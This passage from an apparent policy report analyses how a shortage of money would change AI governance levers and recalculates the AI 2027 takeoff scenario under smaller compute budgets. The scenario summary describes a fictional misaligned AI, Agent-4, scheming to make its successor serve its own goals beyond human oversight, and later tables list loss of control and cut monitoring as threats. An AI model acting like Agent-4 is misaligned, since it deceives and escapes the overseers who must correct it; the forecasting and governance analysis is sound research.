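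Most private customers want AI that works and doesn't embarrass them. They may demand protection for their data or proof that the AI follows instructions. A bank has less reason to ask whether its supplier's unreleased models could escape, because the bank would bear only a small part of the harm.

### Conditions on public money

A government can offer a developer loans, cheap land, electricity or contracts, and ask for safety measures in return. A developer with eager private investors can refuse, but one without them would find it much harder. Public support could therefore be the strongest way to influence developers if money limits scaling.

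Suppose a government guarantees $10 billion of an AI developer's borrowing. It loses most of its influence if it provides the whole guarantee at once. By releasing $2.5 billion at a time, it can require an independent security test before each instalment and stop if the developer fails one. The conditions should also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

The officials in charge may care about safety, but they may also want jobs in their region, a lead over China or access to powerful AI. They might demand the removal of safeguards instead, as the Pentagon dispute suggests. A legislature could reduce this danger by writing the safety conditions into law and having an independent agency check that they are met.

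Stopping payments also becomes harder as a government commits more money. After it has guaranteed $7.5 billion, refusing the last $2.5 billion could bankrupt the developer and leave taxpayers to pay the lenders. The developer's managers know this, so they may not take a threat to refuse seriously.

### Chip export controls

The US government restricts sales of advanced chips mainly to protect its military lead. The controls improve safety if they keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, but they don't make American AI safer.

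When money limits AI, a control of this kind mostly raises the price of compute for its target. Suppose smuggling triples that price. By the waiting-time formula, the buyer then waits five months longer for a given capability if costs fall 13-fold a year, or a year longer if they fall threefold. This temporary delay can help a defender who needs time to fix a flaw.

A shortage of money among American buyers would also put pressure on export controls. Chip companies with unsold stock would have more reason to seek permission to export it, and cheap second-hand chips would be easier to smuggle. Ord expects controls to work less well if more compute goes to inference, because users can spread inference over many smaller sites. Data-centre monitoring and rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers would become less effective for the same reason.

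Controls should remain more effective for the largest training runs, which still need many chips in one place. They would be most useful against a rich rival who could afford to overtake the American leaders during a slowdown, and would do little against someone who needs only a few thousand dollars' worth of inference.

### Would governments go easy on a weak industry?

All these levers could fail if a downturn makes governments more protective of AI companies. A company struggling to survive has more to gain from weaker rules, and lobbying is cheap. Spending $100 million on it would be about 0.2 per cent of the cash OpenAI expects to burn this year. Governments may listen because they fear losing jobs, tax revenue and growth.

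In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated how much growth is at stake. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the present with a world where investment in data centres had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra investment equalled 1.3 per cent of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because companies import most of the equipment. The extra investment and the boom in share prices together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent.

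If the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman writes that this would be nothing like a recession, but notes that the estimate comes from one model and is "not the definitive truth". A crash that spread to banks could be worse than this estimate.

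These figures weaken the economic case for leniency. If a safety rule cut the extra investment by a tenth, and the effect were proportional, GDP would be about 0.03 per cent lower. That is roughly $10 billion a year in an economy of more than $33 trillion. The lost productivity would probably also be small for now. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far. But the loss could grow if AI became much more useful.

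Politicians may still worry more than the totals justify. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, so many voters would notice a drop in their savings if those companies' shares fell. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power, adjusted for costs, fell 13 per cent over the past year. A governor whose state's builders depend on one large data centre has a strong reason to keep its owner happy.

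Not every government will respond this way. 东方财富网 reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, as well as the governorships of important data-centre states such as Texas and Georgia, and that many of them don't want to accelerate AI. Governments also go easy on the industry in good times, as New York did when it reduced its penalties during a boom. The danger is greatest where officials have already lent a developer money or depend on it for a public service, so they should set conditions before providing support.

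### Agreeing to slow down

The best time to negotiate a limit on compute growth may be before anyone needs it, because developers might agree more easily while none of them can afford to grow quickly. On the flat path, each developer's compute grows only 1.3-fold a year. Developers would give up nothing at first by agreeing to stay below 1.5-fold, and the agreement would have little effect. But if funding returned and they all wanted fourfold growth again, the agreement would limit them to 2.25 times their starting compute after two years, instead of 16 times.

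A downturn also gives a failing company more reason to cheat. Suppose secretly breaking the agreement would earn a company $3 billion at once but cost it $1 billion a year afterwards in lost trust. A company that expects to survive for ten years would lose $10 billion and should keep its promise. One that expects to go bankrupt in two would lose only $2 billion and might take the risk.

American competition law is another obstacle. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argue that companies harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal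 agreement*).

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to what they call "collective restraint". But competition discourages companies from slowing down alone, which is the problem the agreement was supposed to solve. In July, senior staff at several leading laboratories had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and Anthropic confirmed in its filing that it won't slow down alone.

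Agreements between AI companies could carry more legal risk in a downturn. When prices are falling and chips sit idle, an agreement to supply less AI looks like an ordinary cartel's attempt to keep prices up. The companies would have to show that they were limiting dangerous research rather than supply to customers. An agreement on security tests or the size of training runs would be easier to defend than one on how much AI they sell.

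The government could remove much of this risk. Amodei asked it for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies needn't wait for one. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

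A law that applied the same limit to every developer would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. It would not cover developers in other countries, and a rich state could use the time to catch up. Until a government acts, companies that are short of money are more likely to slow AI through separate decisions than through a formal agreement, but those decisions will last only as long as the shortage.

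### Levers under an economic limit and a technical ceiling

The table compares how well each lever would work if money ran short and if more compute stopped improving AI.

| Lever | Under an economic limit | Under a technical ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Identifies the few developers that can pay for the largest runs, but misses small models with heavy inference | Becomes less useful as cheaper chips let more developers reach the ceiling |
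| Revenue test | Covers large sellers, but misses rich developers with no sales and reacts a year late | Misses small developers whose models match the leaders' |
| Capability tests | Work if testers use the budget of the richest likely user | Work well, and results stay valid longer |
| Lenders and guarantors | Strong while a developer needs new loans, but they mainly want repayment | Weak for new projects, strong over companies that can't repay old debts |
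| Securities disclosure | More developers have to list and publish accounts, unless the shortage is severe | Shows investors that progress has stopped, but prevents little harm |
| Shareholders | Can refuse to buy new shares, but can't outvote Anthropic's founders | Weaker, because developers need less new money |
| Insurers | Stronger, because developers can't pay for accidents themselves | Can price risks more accurately as AI changes less |
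| Large customers | Stronger, but may demand fewer safeguards | Stronger, because they can switch between similar models |
| Conditions on public money | Potentially the strongest lever if the government pays in stages | Useful mainly in a rescue |
| Chip export controls | Raise a rival's costs and delay it | Delay a rival only until it reaches the ceiling too |
| Agreed slowdown | Cheap to accept and valuable if funding returns, but legally risky | Costs little and adds little unless somebody finds a better method |

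## A published scenario recalculated: AI 2027

*AI 2027* is one of the most widely read scenarios of a fast takeoff. The revenue, spending and chip numbers behind it are public, so anyone can change the budget and work out what else would have to change.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AIs to help build the next. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any person. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and the human staff can barely follow the work. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to make its successor serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the outcome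 as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, though the scenario also has a more hopeful ending.

Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. A delay of a year or two would therefore not show that the mechanism is wrong.

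### The money behind the story

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects the leading company's finances and computing power. Revenue rises from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027, while yearly spending on compute rises from $40 billion to $100 billion. The company has compute equivalent to an average of 4 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Its compute grows 3.4-fold a year because the world's stock grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grows about 1.5-fold. By the end of 2027, 6 per cent of the company's compute runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed.

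The forecast's headline figure is a million copies, but its more detailed table lists 600,000 copies producing 430 tokens a second each, about half as much work. The forecast also gives two figures for compute spending in 2026, $30 billion and $40 billion. Dean describes the projected split of compute between research and customers as a best guess. The calculations below use the million copies and the $40 billion.

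### How 2026 turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, lists several markers for the end of 2026. The table compares these markers and Dean's figures with what happened.

| | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's compute, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100-equivalents | OpenAI: 1.74 million |
| Its compute spending in 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI: about $50 billion |
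| World spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | At least $720 billion of capex planned by four hyperscalers alone |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $55 billion | Anthropic: $65 billion by the end of July |
| Its valuation, end of 2026 | $2.5 trillion | Anthropic: about $2.2 trillion in early December |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI, end of 2026 | 1.9-fold | Two- to threefold at Anthropic, by Cotra's estimate |
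| Time horizon, end of 2026 | About three working weeks, at 80% reliability | About one working week, at 50% reliability |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months, as of February |
| Share of compute that serves customers, 2025 | 30% | OpenAI: about half |

The leading company passed AI 2027's revenue marker at least five months early, and OpenAI planned to spend a quarter more on compute than Dean projected. OpenAI's small lead over the scenario in compute may not be real, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for its number of chips at the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. AI also seems to have sped up research at least as much as the scenario predicted, although its measured time horizon is clearly shorter than predicted.

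The next year of spending doesn't look absurd either. AI 2027 requires the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is "low double-digit" gigawatts. But OpenAI may not be able to pay for this if its revenue stays flat.

### Three budgets from the end of 2026

The recalculation starts from 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2026. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 that year. With three times as much money and chips that are 1.3 times as cost-effective, OpenAI would average 3.5 million in 2026 and have about 6 million by December. Dean's forecast for that date is nearly the same.

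An average of 3.5 million H100-equivalents for $50 billion a year works out to about $14,000 each, so the December fleet costs about $85 billion a year. On the flat path, the developer keeps spending at that December rate. If it instead spent $50 billion again in 2027, it could afford an average of about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, almost a quarter fewer than it had in December, so it would have to give up chips even though its annual budget stayed constant.

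The capability dates are based on the authors' summer estimate that real progress is running at about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an automated coder arrives in mid-2027. This is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. Superintelligence follows about a year later in the scenario, or 16 months later at the slower pace.

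The capability model used earlier, in which algorithmic progress slows gradually, then converts these dates to the other paths. Six months of progress on the growth path takes over 14 months on the flat path and nearly three years on the cut path.

| Result | Growth path | Flat path | Cut path | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, end of 2027 (H100-equivalents) | 24 million | 7.8 million | 3.9 million | Start at 6 million; a dollar buys 1.3 times as much each year |
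| Yearly spending rate, end of 2027 | $260 billion | $85 billion | $43 billion | $14,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026 |
| Automated coder | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 | Late 2029 | 75% of AI 2027's pace; algorithms need compute to improve |
| Superintelligence | Late 2028 | About 2034 | About 2036 | A freeze slows AI researchers as much as human ones |
| Copies at 50 times human speed | 1 million | 325,000 | 160,000 | The scenario's final AI exists and gets 6% of compute |
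| Copies if each needs 100 times the inference | 10,000 | 3,250 | 1,600 | Ord's example of expensive early AI |
| Yearly cost of running them all | $16 billion | $5 billion | $2.6 billion | 6% of the spending rate |
| Who could pay for that many | Hyperscalers, the leading developer, the richest states | The same, plus a second developer and more states | The same, plus many large companies | They can get the model and the chips |
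| First threat | Loss of control inside the developer | Hacking by states and rich gangs | A failing developer cuts monitoring or sells its weights | The software loop is slow |
| First governance lever | Rules for internal models | Conditions on new loans | Public money paid in stages | Investors stay eager only on the growth path |

The growth path is assigned the scenario's million copies, and the other counts are scaled in proportion to compute. Compute on the flat path reaches 1.3 times its starting level instead of four times, so it could run about a third as many copies of the same AI. The growth path has more chips than the 15 million to 20 million that Dean forecasts for the end of 2027, so a strict conversion would raise every count by 20 to 60 per cent and leave the ratios unchanged.

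Price-performance affects the flat and cut columns more. At Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent a year, the flat path would have 8.9 million H100-equivalents and about 370,000 copies.

The superintelligence dates are the least reliable entries. The scenario's own date already includes a powerful software feedback loop, and the conversion assumes that a freeze slows this loop as much as ordinary research, so the 2034 date is a slow case.

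### What the copies would cost

By the table's figures, one copy costs about $16,000 a year, or $1.80 an hour, and thinks 50 times as fast as a person, so an hour of human-speed thinking costs less than four cents. Even if each copy needed 100 times as much inference, that hour would cost under $4, compared with $120 for an engineer. The running cost would have to be more than 3,000 times higher for the engineer to be cheaper. So if Dean is right about efficiency, hardly any jobs are safe because of the price of inference, and an economic limit works almost entirely by delaying the AI's arrival.

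Dean's efficiency figures are optimistic, though. Dean assumes that during 2027 the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable. Dean also assumes that the company designs its own inference chips, with more than twice as much memory bandwidth per unit of computing power as that year's Nvidia chips. Bandwidth largely determines how fast a model can produce tokens. A developer short of money might have to do without these chips, and the copies of its model could then do only about half as much work.

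The 6 per cent share may also be too low. If OpenAI's internal use of AI doubled three more times after October, 1,000 researchers would use nearly $5 billion worth of AI a year at list prices. That is about the entire budget for running AI researchers on the flat path.

### The customers OpenBrain can't afford to lose

In the scenario, OpenBrain gradually shifts its compute to research, and customers' share falls to 13 per cent by the end of 2027. If half of the original 6 million H100-equivalents serve customers, OpenBrain can do this on the growth path without cutting customers' compute, which goes from 3 million to 3.1 million (13 per cent of 24 million). On the flat path, 13 per cent comes to only 1 million, so OpenBrain would have to take away two thirds of the compute behind its sales in the year when investors stopped making up the difference.

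A developer on the flat path therefore can't follow the scenario's research plan unless it can charge customers far more for each answer. If it uses half its compute to serve customers, it has 3.9 million H100-equivalents left for all its research and training. In Dean's forecast, research experiments alone use more than 5 million by the end of 2027.

OpenAI may also have less to gain than OpenBrain from moving compute into experiments. Dean assumed that experiments used 4 per cent of a leading company's compute in 2024 and could grow to 35 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 already went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. The categories don't match exactly, but OpenAI may have made much of the shift that helps OpenBrain in 2027 before the scenario begins.

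### Threats and levers in the story

On the growth path, the scenario's order of threats stays the same. The strongest AI works inside the company, outsiders know little about it, and lenders have little influence. Rules that cover internal models are the first measure to use, before AI does most of the research.

On the flat path, hacking becomes the more urgent problem because it can be done with less capable AI. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. A thousand copies would cost about $75,000 a day at the efficiency Dean expects for early 2027 and a rent of $2.35 an hour per H100. A state could pay that all year, and a rich gang could pay it for a few weeks. Both would first need access to the model, so a lender that made each instalment depend on the security of the weights would be addressing the more urgent risk.

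The theft of Agent-2 also matters more if OpenBrain, the American company, is the only one short of money. At the time of the theft, OpenBrain has about twice the compute of its Chinese rival, which is government-funded. If the rival's compute keeps growing 2.25-fold a year while OpenBrain's grows 1.3-fold, the rival catches up in about 15 months.

So far, the real race looks different from the scenario's. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the scenario's section on China more of a miss, because the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11 per cent in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, 5 per cent of the world's total would have been about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone had.

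AI 2027 barely covers the cut path's first threat because OpenBrain never runs short of money. To include that threat, a writer would have to add characters such as creditors, a buyer for the weights and a finance ministry.

### The same table with a fast software loop

Suppose that AI labour can replace most experiments. Once coding is automated, algorithms then improve at the accelerating rate of the earlier example with σ above 1. On the growth path, going from automated coder to superintelligence requires roughly a 35-fold increase in effective compute. With algorithms improving at this accelerating rate, the flat path achieves the same increase in about 20 months.

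| Entry | Growth path | Flat path | Cut path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Late 2028 becomes autumn 2028 | About 2034 becomes late 2029 | About 2036 becomes mid-2031 |
| Inference saving needed to run 1 million copies | None | Threefold | Sixfold |
| First threat | Unchanged | Becomes loss of control inside the developer | Stays the same until coding is automated, then becomes loss of control |
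| First governance lever | Unchanged | Becomes rules for internal models | Public money, with conditions that cover internal models |

Compute, spending and the date of the automated coder do not change. The growth column hardly changes, because AI 2027 already includes a fast software loop. But the delay from a frozen budget shrinks from about five years to a little over one. An argument from the first table that a funding shortage gives governments until the 2030s would therefore depend almost entirely on the software loop being slow.

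The delay also depends on when the freeze starts. If the automated coder arrives in mid-2027 and tighter credit reduces the supply of compute only from late 2027, the flat path's delay to that milestone does not occur.

### What the authors have said since

The authors' forecasts moved later, then earlier again. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because AI coding had improved faster than expected. In the summer the group estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, up from about 65 per cent in February. In their latest forecast, Lifland and others say a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which is close to the original scenario.

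The AI Futures Project has considered slower growth in compute, though not a freeze. In February it calculated that at 65 per cent of the scenario's original pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When it allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, the range moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In a reply to a reader, the group added that it projects compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the late outcomes over more years. Slower growth therefore matters most if automation doesn't come soon.

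The authors have lowered their forecast of the world's total compute. They originally expected 435 gigawatts by 2030, but Europe 2031, which follows their newer unpublished work, expects about 370 gigawatts by 2031. The reduction is due to a shortage of chip-making machines, so it doesn't support a forecast that investors will stop paying.

Since the summer, the AI Futures Project has based its forecasts partly on revenue, which could mislead anyone studying an economic limit. It made this change after finding that the leading company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it now guesses how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. If a price war kept revenue down, this method would give a later date even if AI were improving as fast as before. The group acknowledges that the method leaves out profit margins and the share of compute that serves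 customers. The group gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, which is a better guide when prices are unstable.

The forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group had government intervention in mind, but the assumption also rules out slowdowns caused by investors refusing to pay. The dates are therefore safest to read as forecasts for a world without a severe funding shortage.

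*AI 2040*, a second scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. Kokotajlo warned that if such an agreement broke down, developers could race again with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. The plan therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal fails. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in July that his median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

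A funding shortage would slow AI without any such safeguard. It would also leave less spare compute, because a developer on the flat path takes almost nine years to increase its compute tenfold. The greater danger is a compute overhang elsewhere in the industry.

One of the smaller measures Rodriguez and Cox list from the interview is a rule that companies use 80 per cent of their compute for customers and 20 per cent for research and development. On the growth path, a company would have 4.8 million H100-equivalents for research and development after a year under this rule. A developer on the flat path that kept its present even split would have 3.9 million for the same work. At least in the first year, the rule would restrain research at a rich company almost as much as a budget freeze, and the company could keep increasing its sales.

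### A checklist for judging a revised scenario

1. Are the units clear? A chip count can measure arithmetic or memory bandwidth. Dean's 10,000 custom inference chips equal 1 million H100s by the first measure and 2 million by the second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) compares chips by their 8-bit arithmetic, so its totals say little about how fast a fleet can run a model. A yearly average and a December figure can also differ by more than half, as they do for OpenAI in 2026.

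2. Which limit has the writer assumed, and do the scenario's chip rents and delivery times fit it? If some chips sit idle while other buyers queue, the writer needs to explain who is short of what.

3. Does it include the cost of running the AI? The writer should give the number of copies, their speed, the share of compute they use and the price of one completed task. A million copies at human speed do a fiftieth of the work of a million at 50 times human speed. If the copies get their chips from customers, the lost revenue is part of the cost.

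4. Does it keep a one-off cut separate from slower growth? Someone who treats the cut path's first-year fall of 35 per cent as a yearly rate would have only 1.6 million H100-equivalents left after three years, when the right figure is 6.6 million.

5. Do the conclusions survive a fast software loop? The writer should recalculate the dates with σ above 1 and mark every recommendation that changes. A proposal to wait for chip prices or credit markets to slow AI down fails this test. A proposal to inspect the models that developers use internally passes it, because the inspections would be useful on all three paths.
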